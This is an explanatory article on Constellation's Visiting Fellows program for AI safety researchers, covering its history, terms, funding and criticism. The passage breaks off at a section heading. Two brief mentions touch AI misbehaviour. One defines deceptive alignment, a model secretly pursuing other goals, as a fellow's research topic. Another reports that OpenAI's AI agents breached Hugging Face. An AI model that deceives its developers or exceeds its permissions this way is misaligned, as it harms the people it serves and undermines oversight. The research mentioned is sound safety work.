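# Constellation's Visiting Fellows Program for AI Safety Researchers

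## Constellation and how the program began

Constellation is a research center in Berkeley, California, where people from many organizations share one office while they work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of them are employed elsewhere, by nonprofits, universities, AI companies, think tanks or governments. The center's Visiting Fellows program brings in researchers who don't normally work there and hosts them for three to six months. Fellows continue projects they have already started, and Constellation pays for their travel, housing, meals and desk.

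Constellation describes the center as a project of the Constellation Institute, an independent US charity with 501(c)(3) status. The Institute's stated purpose is the safe development, deployment and governance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Constellation's website lists the dangers as a permanent loss of human control to AIs, mass deaths or human extinction, and authoritarian regimes that nobody can dislodge. In response, Constellation runs the shared office, places people in jobs, helps founders start organizations and helps existing ones grow. This is field-building, which means increasing the number, skill or connections of the people in a field rather than doing the field's research.

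### An office inside Redwood Research

Constellation began as an office run as a side activity by Redwood Research, a Berkeley AI safety nonprofit that started in 2021. In an early hiring post, Redwood said it created the office to foster "knowledge-sharing and collaboration between longtermist organizations". Longtermists hold that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now, and many see AI as the main threat to it. Staff of the Alignment Research Center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy often worked from the office.

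The office soon took up much of Redwood's attention. In its 2022 tax filing, reproduced in Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, Redwood listed Constellation before AI research among its activities, and it employed James Bregan full-time as head of Constellation operations. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy's grant notice *Constellation* still described the office as a project of Redwood.

Constellation separated from Redwood later that year. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a profile drawn from tax filings, shows that the new nonprofit formed and began operating in 2023 and had 13 employees. Redwood transferred the Constellation program to it, along with $4,341,360 in grant money earmarked for the program.

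Salaries narrow the date further. According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, Redwood paid its co-founder Nate Thomas $183,333 in 2023 and Bregan $145,833, and a related organization paid the rest of their salaries. LucidoData's *Constellation Research Center Inc* shows that this organization was the new nonprofit, which paid the matching sums. In 2024 it paid Thomas about $275,000 and Bregan about $250,000. At those rates, Redwood's 2023 payments closely match eight months of Thomas's salary and seven of Bregan's, so Bregan probably moved to the nonprofit at the start of August 2023 and Thomas at the start of September. These dates are inferred from payroll figures, not taken from an announcement.

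The new nonprofit's tax-exempt ruling dates from January 2024, according to Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*. A 2024 filing on Siviq shows Redwood transferring a further $250,000 grant and $429,955 of office improvements to it. The corporation has since changed its name from Constellation Research Center to Constellation Institute, keeping the same tax number. Constellation was formally independent in its first years, but Thomas and Bregan held senior positions at both organizations. Thomas stayed on as chair of Redwood's board, and Bregan was Redwood's secretary and treasurer in 2024. Cause IQ also listed the new nonprofit as a subordinate of Redwood.

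Thomas led Redwood for two years before becoming Constellation's first chief executive, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. By March 2026, The Org's *Nate Thomas* listed him as a former chief executive and current "Founder & Advisor". Constellation's *Director of Business Operations*, an undated job advertisement, lists Meghna Mann as president and a board made up of Thomas, Bregan, Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI. When it was posted, Nicole Ross ran the convening team, which brings different parts of the field together. She has since become interim chief executive, according to Constellation's staff page, which lists no permanent chief executive. She previously worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

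### MLAB and REMIX

Redwood trained new researchers at Constellation before Constellation invited established ones. The first program was the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021) invited about 20 "technically talented effective altruists" to three weeks of intensive teaching in January 2022. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and much of the early AI safety field came out of it. Co-author Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. Redwood ran the bootcamp with Lightcone Infrastructure, whose staff also used the office.

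Redwood Research planned for participants to first learn PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks, and use it to rebuild common network components. In the second week, they would rebuild two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT, from scratch. In the third, they would train such models and analyze the results. Anyone who could stay for a fourth week could do a project.

In the end 28 people took part. In *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, Buck and Nadeau (2022) then announced a larger round of about 40 places for August 2022. Each day included around eight hours of programming in pairs, plus lectures and reading. Redwood Research hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first round, although about two-thirds of those attending were students who could not yet take a job.

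The second program moved from teaching to research. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) offered 30 to 50 people at least a month of paid work in Berkeley, mostly in December 2022 and January 2023. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts responsible. Redwood had already used this approach to study how a small language model works out, in a sentence about Alice giving away an apple, that the apple goes to Bob. After a week of training, small groups would look for explanations of other behaviors and check them with causal scrubbing, a Redwood method that derives tests from a proposed explanation. These tests could show that an explanation was wrong, but not that it was right.

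In that post, Shlegeris guessed that the research would be worth the money spent, but he saw strong reasons to doubt it, because the project was unusual and it would be odd if a large group could make progress simply by working together. Redwood's decision to go ahead therefore rested partly on what he called "more boring, capacity-building considerations", such as training people and learning to run large projects. A shared office full of safety researchers is a natural place to do both. But neither program had much to offer researchers who already knew the field and had a project to work on.

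### The announcement of autumn 2023

Constellation's first program for such people came soon after the apparent handover from Redwood. In autumn 2023, Constellation announced two programs to support the growing number of people in AI safety. One, the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program (later renamed Visiting Fellows), would bring around 20 researchers to the Berkeley office to continue their own research, meet leading safety researchers, exchange ideas and look for collaborators. It would run for just under eight weeks, from January 8 to March 1, 2024.

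The Astra Fellowship would also take around 20 people and start on the same day, but it would last until April 1, and its fellows would do research with experienced advisors. Constellation covered housing and travel in both programs but paid a stipend only in Astra, since visiting researchers would normally have an income already.

Both programs had flexible start and end dates. Constellation encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure of their fit, especially women and underrepresented minorities. Anyone could refer a candidate through a form. Constellation moved the deadline from November 10 to November 17 in the version of the announcement it posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

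As evidence of its experience, Constellation cited its part in running MLAB and REMIX and reported that over 15 participants in its past programs were working on AI safety. Their employers included the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Redwood and Open Philanthropy. It is hard to judge whether 15 is a lot, because the two bootcamps and REMIX had room for roughly 100 people in total, but some may have attended more than one, and many of the bootcamp participants were still students. The figure also doesn't account for what these people would have done without the training.

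### New names, longer stays and quarterly cohorts

The program has changed its name twice. An older version of its program page, Constellation's *Visiting Fellows*, lists five people as "2024 Visiting Fellows", so Constellation either adopted that name during 2024 or later applied it to earlier visitors. By 2026 the heading was *Visiting Fellowship*. The program's description changed little. Constellation's *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*, an older list of programs, still describes participants as connecting with leading researchers, exchanging ideas and finding collaborators while they continue their work in Berkeley, but it calls them "professionals" instead of "researchers". That list also includes Astra among past programs, so the visiting program continued for a time without its companion. Astra was taking applications again in spring 2026.

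A bigger change was the length of the stay. When Constellation (2025) opened applications on May 16, 2025, the program lasted three to six months, 1.5 to 3 times as long as the first one. The 2025 call gives no reason for the extension, but it emphasizes things that take time to happen, such as a chance conversation over lunch, an offer of help, and a later joint project. The program was for people who had not spent much time in the office before, especially those from outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Constellation also advertised beyond its usual forums. A few days later, the computer science department at the University of Southern California passed the call on to its doctoral students in USC Viterbi's *[PhD] Berkeley AI Fellowship Opportunity* (2025).

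By then Constellation was also promising a new cohort every quarter. With the longer stay, a fellow who remains for six months will usually share the office with the next cohort. Public calls document four cohorts.

| Cohort | Name at the time | Planned stay | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024 | Visiting Researcher Program | January 8 to March 1, 2024 | Closed in November 2023 |
| Fall 2025 | Visiting Fellows | Three to six months from September 2025 | May 16 to June 13, 2025 |
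| Winter 2025–26 | Visiting Fellows | Three to six months, starting around December 2025 | Closed October 6, 2025 |
| Fall 2026 | Visiting Fellowship | Three to six months | Open in May 2026, closed by August |

*Visiting Fellow*, a listing on an effective altruism job site, gives the winter 2025–26 dates as December to February. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed the fall 2026 call in May 2026. The record is surely incomplete. If the program ran quarterly, it would also have had spring and summer cohorts in 2026, and the people Constellation calls 2024 fellows may not all have come in the first winter.

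In August 2026 there was no call for 2027. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* page listed fall applications as closed and offered a form for registering interest. The lack of a call is weak evidence about whether the program will continue, because on the previous year's timetable the next winter's deadline would have fallen in October.

Constellation also gives only a rough total of fellows, more than 100 researchers from around the world, in an undated description of its work. It did not state the number of places in its 2025 and 2026 calls, so outsiders cannot check the total by adding up cohorts.

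### How large the workplace has become

Visiting fellows who came in 2026 joined a much busier office than the first group did, though the size of the increase is hard to determine because the published figures measure different things. Open Philanthropy reported in a June 2023 notice that staff from roughly 20 organizations used the office, while Constellation's later figures count people. Constellation stated in an early 2025 job advertisement, *Site Operations Lead*, that the workspace hosts over 100 people a week. It gave the figure as over 200 in a 2026 advertisement, *Events Coordinator*, in an otherwise identical sentence. These two figures are the best comparison available, and they suggest that weekly use about doubled in a year or so, but both are round minimums from Constellation's own recruiting material.

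Other published figures are easy to confuse with these. The 2026 fellowship page offers contact with "over 100 researchers", counting only people who work on Constellation's focus areas and not others who use the building. The advertisement for a director of business operations gives a network of more than 600, which presumably includes occasional visitors. Constellation's own staff grew from 13 employees in 2023 to about 30 at the time of that advertisement and 49 in June 2026. The last figure comes from *Constellation Institute*, an employer profile on Built In LA.

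Visiting Fellows accounts for only some of the extra people. Constellation's research staff now also support Anthropic's and OpenAI's own fellowships. OpenAI's program runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and OpenAI offered its fellows workspace at Constellation. The fall 2026 visiting fellows therefore share the building with people selected and mentored by an AI company.

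## How fellows are selected and what they receive

### Who can apply

The Visiting Fellows program is for people who already work full-time on AI safety. Constellation asks that applicants work on one of its focus areas or something closely related. In its May 2025 call, these areas included safety, governance, forecasting and moral patienthood. Moral patienthood is the question of which beings, possibly including AI systems, have interests that count morally.

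In its 2025 call, Constellation also described an ideal candidate as someone who already had funding and had either a mentor for the project or enough experience to direct most of the work alone. This is because Constellation gives visiting fellows a place to work and people to talk to, but doesn't employ them or assign them supervisors.

The program was open to engineers, entrepreneurs and other professionals as well as researchers, according to a notice in the CS@USC Newsletter. The job-site listing *Visiting Fellow* offered places to individuals and teams of any nationality.

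In 2025, fellows had to be new to the office. This makes sense if the aim is to introduce people to each other, since a researcher who is already there every week has less to gain. The 2026 terms omit this condition. In a 2026 post about its Astra Fellowship, Constellation suggested the visiting program to people with "a strong pitch and full-time AI safety experience", which is the closest thing to public guidance on what a good application contains.

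### Applying and being chosen

Constellation estimated in 2025 that the application would take 20 to 45 minutes, and it kept applications open for four weeks. Anyone can still refer a candidate, now by email.

Constellation has not published an acceptance rate or scoring criteria for the program. It also hasn't named a selection panel or said how many people apply.

Judging by Constellation's job advertisements, its own staff probably make most of the selection decisions, though they may consult outside researchers. *Program Manager* lists finding and selecting participants as part of the job and gives running Visiting Fellows as an example. In *Program Manager, Hosting*, an advertisement from 2025, the manager would handle applications, find promising people through direct outreach and contacts at key organizations, and need to judge candidates' "technical depth and research quality". Some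 fellows presumably apply because a staff member suggested it, so even a published acceptance rate would be hard to interpret.

Constellation's *Program Manager, Community* gives a figure of over 100 visiting fellows in 2024, with stays of three months or more. That would be about 25 people a quarter, compared with the 20 or so planned for the first winter. The length of the stays suggests that Constellation had extended them well before the 2025 call.

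Successful applicants don't have long to prepare. The fall 2025 application deadline was about 11 weeks before the start of September, and the winter deadline was about eight weeks before the start of December. Constellation had to choose the fellows in that time, and the fellows had to arrange leave from work and, if they came from abroad, permission to enter the country.

### The terms of the stay

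Constellation provides or pays for housing in Berkeley for the whole fellowship and covers travel there and back. In 2025, it reimbursed fellows for travel, so they presumably had to buy their tickets first. Fellows can use the office at any hour and get lunch and dinner there every weekday. Constellation also offers international applicants guidance on getting a visa, though this is not a promise to sponsor one.

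Fellows' main obligation is attendance. Constellation doesn't allow remote participation and generally expects fellows to be in the office at least three days a week on average. They set their own hours, and no activity is mandatory. They can join the program late or leave it early as long as they are there for most of it.

Fellows can return, but they can spend a total of no more than six months in the program within any two-year period. Someone who uses all six months at once would have to wait 18 months before coming back. The limit prevents fellows from using the program as permanent free office space and leaves more room for newcomers.

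### How the program is meant to work

Constellation says it runs the fellowship to help people make intellectual progress on AI safety and strengthen their networks. It relies mostly on unplanned conversation to do this. Its *General expression of interest*, a recruiting notice for programs staff, describes shared space with "lightweight facilitation, to encourage self-directed cooperation". Constellation hopes that people who get to know each other will exchange ideas, give feedback, make introductions and sometimes work together. They may also discover that two groups are about to duplicate work, or that nobody is working on something important.

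This happens mainly at meals, where people from different organizations sit together without anyone having to arrange a meeting. It also happens in offices, and Constellation points out that fellows can stop by someone's office and get an opinion on the spot. A researcher in another city would have to send an email, and might not know whom to ask. Constellation also offers regular talks and introductions by its staff.

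The program depends heavily on casual contact, but Constellation was slow to put anyone in charge of it. When Constellation advertised for a community manager to look after meals, office layout, Slack and the general culture, it acknowledged that this work had "received little focus for a year or more" and had never had a dedicated owner. The advertisement's count already includes the 2024 fellows, so this period probably overlapped with much of the program's first year. Constellation has since filled the post.

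Visitors describe the kind of contact that Constellation hopes for. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recounts a two-week visit to one of the resident organizations by a guest with a background in statistical physics. On the first day, the guest learned that 15 to 20 safety organizations worked in the building, and was surprised that so many existed anywhere. Conversations were open and mostly about people's work, but occasionally turned to other subjects, such as the differences between Mandarin and Cantonese. The guest also "made a concerted effort to sit at different tables", so a shyer visitor, or one with a deadline, might meet far fewer people.

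Other accounts are shorter and come from people with ties to Constellation. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the forecasting and research group Epoch AI and a 2024 visiting fellow, says in a testimonial Constellation published that every lunch there "sparks rich discussions about AI's future". The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes worked from the office, recommended the fellowship as a way to meet people in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 382* in 2025. These accounts make it believable that fellows have many good conversations, but none of them shows a conversation leading to a piece of research, which is the harder part of the case for the program.

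### Who may be unable to come

Constellation doesn't pay visiting fellows a stipend. This matters little to someone whose university or employer keeps paying a salary, or whose grant can be spent anywhere. It is a bigger problem for independent researchers between grants and for people who would have to take unpaid leave. Fellows get free housing in Berkeley, but they may still have to pay rent on a home elsewhere or support a family there. Constellation hasn't published data on who decides against applying, so the number of people this excludes is unknown.

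The lack of pay also affects selection. Before Constellation considers an applicant, an employer, university or grantmaker has usually decided that the person's work is worth funding. This probably saves Constellation some effort in judging quality, but it favors people whom established institutions already support.

Constellation asks applicants whether funding is a barrier, and says it may arrange a paid residency or help them find money. It hasn't reported how often it does either.

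### The Astra Fellowship

Astra addresses the problem of money directly, but it serves people at a different career stage. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* describes a program that brings talented people into AI safety, mentors them and helps them move into full-time jobs or start organizations. Astra fellows typically arrive looking for a project and a job, while visiting fellows already have a project and usually return to an existing job.

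The program has not run continuously. Its first round ran from January to April 2024, alongside the first visiting researchers. Constellation referred people it had accepted to AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, which agreed to give them grants of $15,000 for ten weeks of research. These terms still appear at the bottom of an older Visiting Fellows page on Constellation's website, where readers could easily mistake them for the terms of the program described there.

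Astra then lapsed. Constellation's job advertisement *Talent Mobilization Lead* described Visiting Fellows as a current program and Astra as one Constellation had run "previously". Constellation reopened Astra applications in August 2025 for a cohort starting on January 5, 2026. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Astra Fellowship* gave the length as three to six months, which matches the published timetable of three months plus a three-month extension. Constellation then set the next round at five months, from September 2026 to February 2027.

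In 2026, Astra fellows receive $8,400 a month, or $42,000 over five months. That is about $1,940 a week, compared with $1,500 under the 2024 grants. But Constellation also covered housing for the first Astra fellows and doesn't list it among the 2026 benefits. If fellows now pay their own rent, a room in Berkeley could easily use up the extra $1,900 or so a month.

Astra fellows who run machine learning experiments also get a budget for compute, meaning time on the specialized computers that train and run AI models. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists a limit of $15,000 a month. A fellow who used the full amount every month would spend $75,000 over the program, considerably more than the stipend. Astra fellows working on strategy and governance instead get $2,000 for travel to workshops and conferences, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance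 Stream*. Constellation doesn't advertise either budget to visiting fellows, whose own funders presumably pay for their research.

Astra fellows also get more supervision than visiting fellows. They normally meet a senior expert every week, and a research manager as well. The mentors come from organizations such as Redwood Research, the think tank RAND and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Most Astra fellows work on something close to their mentor's interests. Visiting fellows can ask similar experts for advice at lunch, but no expert has agreed to advise them every week.

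Constellation is also much more open about how it selects Astra fellows. Applicants to the empirical stream have an initial screening, a coding test with a reference check, further work tests and an interview. Strategy applicants have a screening, tests or writing samples chosen by individual mentors, and an interview. Both streams require at least two references, and Constellation encourages applicants to include one from its own network if they can. This favors people who already have connections there, whereas in its 2025 call for visiting fellows, Constellation sought people who didn't know the office well.

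The boundary between Astra and the Visiting Fellows Program isn't always clear. Constellation said that Astra applicants for the January 2026 cohort needed no previous experience in AI safety, but it expects strategy applicants for the September round to have some. It also invites professionals with several years of full-time work in the field to apply for an independent route without a mentor, though it expects to take only a few. These professionals might also qualify as visiting fellows, in which case they would choose between a stipend with a research manager and a more flexible stay with free housing.

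### Residencies and company fellowships

Constellation has offered other ways to work in the building. It said in an advertisement for a talent mobilization lead that it supported individual researchers through a Residency. The Residency isn't in Constellation's 2026 list, *Programs*, and it isn't clear whether it is the same as the "paid residency" that Constellation may arrange for visiting applicants.

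The Generator Residency is a separate program that Constellation runs with Kairos, another field-building organization. It is for generalists who want to build projects that support the field, such as workshops or a directory of talent. The first cohort had 27 residents, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board reported in 2026 that the residency lasts three months and pays $6,000 a month plus housing and travel.

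The AI companies' fellowships are closer to Astra. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, roughly twice Astra's rate, or about $67,000 over four months. Constellation manages the applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley office where many of the fellows work. Anthropic's researchers supervise the projects, which should lead to a public result such as a paper. Anthropic reports making full-time offers to over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts. Unlike Constellation's own programs, the fellowship is open only to people who have, or can get on their own, permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

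OpenAI (2026) describes its Safety Fellowship as a pilot lasting nearly 21 weeks. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, mentoring and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. They can work at Constellation or remotely, and OpenAI expects each to produce a substantial paper, benchmark or dataset. Constellation does not require such output from its visiting fellows, whose obligations are to their own employers and funders.

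| Program, on 2026 terms | Length | Pay | Research budget | Assigned mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting Fellowship | Three to six months | None; housing, travel and weekday meals covered | None advertised | No |
| Astra Fellowship | Five months | $42,000 | Up to $75,000 for compute, or $2,000 for travel | Usually |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months | About $67,000 | About $60,000 for compute, plus other research expenses | Yes |
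| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 21 weeks | Monthly stipend, amount not in the announcement | Compute support, amount not in the announcement | Yes |

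## Who pays for Constellation, and the dispute over its funder's influence

Visiting fellows bring their own salaries or grants, but Constellation has to raise the money to host them. Its largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2023 an anonymous group of critics argued that Open Philanthropy and the people it funded had become too close.

### The known grants

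In June 2023, while the office was still a Redwood project, Open Philanthropy recommended a $3 million grant to support it. A further $3.2 million for general support followed, apparently in 2024, and by then Open Philanthropy was describing Constellation as independent. In June 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants, totaling $16.75 million, for programs and operating costs. Together these grants come to $22.95 million.

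The June 2024 funding is the most likely to have paid for visiting fellows. Open Philanthropy said it was for research, workshops on AI alignment, and field-building "such as residencies and fellowship programs". Constellation was already hosting visiting fellows that year, so the program fits that description, but its other residencies and fellowships do too. No known grant names the Visiting Fellows program or gives its budget, so outsiders can't work out what it costs to host a fellow.

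The $22.95 million also leaves out what Open Philanthropy had already given through Redwood Research. It granted Redwood $10 million in 2021 and another $10 million in 2022. Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that around a third of the $20 million was for running Constellation. Adding that share brings the total to nearly $30 million.

Coefficient Giving has made no publicly known grants to Constellation in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that support has stopped, because the tax records suggest the 2024 grants were meant to last more than a year.

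### What the tax returns add

The new nonprofit's first tax return covers 2023, when it operated for only part of the year. According to Cause IQ, it took in $5.96 million and spent $2.81 million. Nearly three-quarters of the income was money Redwood transferred when the two separated. Another $1.06 million came from program services, meaning money a charity earns through its work. This was probably paid by organizations using the office, since Open Philanthropy had paid Redwood for the space its staff used. If so, Open Philanthropy was a customer as well as a funder, and users' fees covered more than a third of Constellation's spending that year.

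Constellation's revenue roughly doubled in 2024, to $12.6 million according to LucidoData or $13.1 million according to Holdings. Both figures are well below the $16.75 million that Open Philanthropy awarded Constellation that June, so it presumably recorded some of the money in later years.

Constellation's assets grew from $4.5 million to $18.3 million over the same year, but it didn't necessarily have $18.3 million to spend. The increase was larger than the year's revenue, so part of it must reflect growth in debts or other obligations. A long office lease may be the reason, since accounting rules treat it as both an asset and a debt. LucidoData lists 2024 expenses as zero, which must be a gap in the data, because the same page lists salaries.

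The 2025 return may not be public for some time. The tax authorities received the 2023 return in November 2024, so on the same schedule they would receive the 2025 return in November 2026. Cause IQ shows that California listed the charity's state registration as delinquent in February 2025, a status that formally bars a charity from operating or raising money there. Late paperwork often causes this, and Holdings shows the federal tax exemption as active.

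Other donors are hard to identify. Contributions in 2023 beyond Redwood's transfer came to about $554,000, and Cause IQ doesn't name the donors. Constellation doesn't list donors alongside the staff and strategies on its website. Anthropic and OpenAI may pay for Constellation staff's work on the two companies' fellowships, but no such payment is publicly known.

### The funder in the building

Open Philanthropy disclosed in its June 2023 grant notice that some of its staff worked from Constellation's office. Constellation has also listed some of the grantmaker's employees as Astra mentors. Nicole Ross and others have worked for both organizations. Eli Rose, a former program director at Coefficient Giving, is starting an AI strategy research organization with a Constellation resident, according to *Benjamin Chang*, a mentor profile from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers.

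The June 2024 grants to Constellation were in the area covered by Rose's old job. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Open Philanthropy’s New Leadership Team* announced that Claire Zabel was stepping down as head of the team that tries to increase the number of people working on global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *Eli Rose* describes Rose as leading that team and overseeing its grantmaking. LucidoData lists an Eli Rose as an unpaid officer of Constellation in 2023 and 2024, but gives only the name, so this could be someone else. If it was the grantmaker, a senior employee of the funder was helping to govern the recipient. The board listed in Constellation's later job advertisement doesn't include Rose.

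A grantmaker who has lunch with researchers can judge their work directly and may hear about a good project before anyone applies for funding. But a researcher may hesitate to attack a favored idea in front of someone who could fund next year's salary. Visiting fellows are especially likely to experience both, because many of them presumably live on grants and the program relies on informal conversation.

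### The Omega critique

In March 2023, an anonymous group calling itself Omega published a long critique of Redwood, which then ran Constellation, on the Effective Altruism Forum, after showing Redwood a draft. Omega alleged that two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and that a Redwood board member was married to another Open Philanthropy grantmaker. One of Open Philanthropy's co-chief executives also sat on Redwood's board. Omega thought that poorly controlled conflicts of interest might partly explain why such a young organization had received so much money.

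Part of the argument was that Open Philanthropy's staff could learn about Redwood's plans by talking to people in the shared office, and that Redwood therefore had less reason to publish work that other evaluators could check.

One commenter replied that funders often take board seats and that doing so is responsible. Thomas thanked the authors and said he shared many of their concerns but also had important disagreements. He attributed Redwood's low research output largely to its structure and management. Another reader was surprised that Redwood had not responded to the charge about conflicts of interest, since it had seen the critique in advance.

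Another exchange in the comments suggests that, even without favoritism, people who see grantmakers every day have an advantage when grantmakers are short of time. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, was disappointed that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded several academics he considered obvious choices. He guessed that it had spent much more staff time on Redwood than on most grants. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that Steinhardt's list had arrived in late 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had left many grantees short of money and their applications were taking up all the grantmaker's time. The grantmaker admitted that it would have been better to contact at least a few of the academics sooner.

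#### Pressure to conform

Omega's best-known charge about the office itself was that more than 10 people, five of them Constellation members, felt pressure to conform or defer to others there, for example in lunch conversations. The commenter Larks objected that the claim, as first worded, was too broad to mean anything. Larks argued that every organization puts some pressure on its members, for example to wipe down exercise machines after use, and that readers could not tell whether Constellation was any worse.

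Omega conceded that the claim was hard to judge and revised it, explaining that people felt they had to act as they thought the funders and senior leaders wanted in order to fit in. Omega believed this pressure was stronger at Constellation than at Lightcone's office or Open Philanthropy's own offices. The comparison with Open Philanthropy is a little surprising, since one would expect a funder's influence to be greatest in its own offices. People may defer more to a grantmaker when they hope for a grant than when they are colleagues, but Omega didn't offer evidence for this or any other explanation.

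Bill, a manager who helped run Constellation, replied that being welcoming to members and visitors was important to the center's mission. He invited people to email him with feedback. Constellation already had an anonymous form for members, but it wasn't set up for outsiders.

#### Diversity and treatment of people

Several people told Omega that they felt uncomfortable visiting Constellation because of an unhealthy work culture and a lack of gender and racial diversity. Five to 10 people, including two or three Constellation members, felt that others saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues, inside and outside the office. Omega acknowledged that AI safety was a mostly male field and that Redwood wasn't responsible for the overlap between work and social life in the Bay Area, but argued that its culture made the problem worse.

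A woman who worked at ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now the nonprofit METR, gave a very different account. She felt very comfortable at Constellation, and had never felt she needed to defer to anyone or that people there valued her for her dating potential rather than her ideas. She added that she was socially close to Redwood and sometimes didn't notice things that bothered others, so her experience might not be strong evidence. She also found the office useful because ARC Evals could start work there without having to find its own space. Redwood's training and recruiting had supplied three of the group's employees and two people on work trials, more than any other source.

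Omega's other complaints were about Redwood as an employer. They included dismissals with little warning after a personal crisis, frequent burnout and work trials of up to four months. Redwood disputed that its leaders gave work culture a low priority. A commenter who had worked there described a similarly bad experience. Another had learned from an automated email that a contract had ended early, but attributed this to a communication problem after talking to Buck Shlegeris. These complaints have little bearing on visiting fellows, who don't work for their host.

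#### How much weight the critique can bear

The accusations rest on unnamed sources, and forum moderators advised readers to wait for corroboration before relying heavily on anonymous posts of this kind. Omega corrected mistakes, for example by removing a complaint about flirting when the person who had made it explained that the incident hadn't happened at Constellation. The critique appeared about nine months before the first visiting researchers arrived, and Constellation has since left Redwood and changed its chief executive. The critique is evidence that some people disliked the office in early 2023, but it can't show what visiting fellows have experienced.

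Omega promised a separate post about Constellation, which would also examine how Open Philanthropy chose which kinds of safety research to support. Bill put off a fuller reply until then. But Omega then named the AI company Conjecture, followed by Anthropic, as its next subjects. It published the critique of Conjecture and discussed it with readers, but the post on Constellation doesn't seem to have appeared. One Omega author had explained that the critiques took a lot of time and that a technical co-author was busy with other things.

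### Later criticism of the field

Other writers have since made a similar argument about AI safety as a whole. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* doesn't mention Constellation, but it warns that groupthink can pass for truth when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings. One of its examples is the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called this enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

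The article also explains why people put up with insularity. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing members for a new team, found it much easier to consider someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the article is some evidence that people who take the grantmaker's money can still criticize its position in the field.

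The Visiting Fellows program could ease this problem by bringing in people with ideas that the office's regulars haven't considered, but could also make it worse, because some fellows probably arrive with funding from the same grantmaker.

More donors may be on the way. Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (September 2026) that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Stan worried that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' market value. The article's main example was Redwood, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. New donors could make Constellation less dependent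 on a single grantmaker, but many of them would owe their wealth to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose fellowships Constellation already helps to run.

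## What fellows did, and what the evidence shows

### Eight fellows and their work

Constellation says it hosted over 100 visiting fellows in 2024 but has named few of them. It introduced five on an older version of the program page.

Two of the five already held senior positions. Jaime Sevilla directed Epoch AI, and Constellation still listed him as Epoch's executive director in 2026. Sarah Schwettmann was a research scientist at MIT who worked on automated interpretability, which means using AI to help explain what happens inside other AI systems. She had also co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for this purpose. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) lists her as a workshop participant affiliated with Transluce. Constellation doesn't say what either of them worked on in Berkeley.

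Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer, studied how liability rules and insurance could give language model developers a reason to behave responsibly. One of her specialties is nuclear law, which is useful here because many countries require nuclear plant operators to insure against accidents. She has a doctorate from Berkeley's law school and co-founded the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which supports academic work on AI law. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI and a doctoral student at the Quebec institute Mila, worked on infrastructure for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a flight. Alex Mallen came from the research group EleutherAI and studied how to get knowledge out of capable models when good human supervision is scarce. He now works at Redwood Research.

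Erik Jenner praises the fellowship in a testimonial, but the dates of his fellowship aren't public. He was a doctoral student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI before he joined Google DeepMind in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*. ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* lists Olli Järviniemi, who has a PhD in pure mathematics from the University of Turku in Finland, as a visiting fellow. He ran experiments on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want while secretly pursuing other goals.

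Romeo Dean spent six months as an Astra fellow forecasting the AI chip industry and how governments might respond to AI. He continued his forecasting as a visiting fellow before joining the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, according to its undated profile, *Romeo Dean*. The 2025 rule that fellows be new to the office would have excluded him.

Constellation names no fellows on its 2026 program page, so the known cases say little about the cohorts of 2025 and 2026.

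### Mallen's paper on cheap and expensive labels

Mallen and Chan each published a paper that closely matches the project Constellation describes. Neither paper mentions Constellation, so the only evidence of a connection is the topics and dates.

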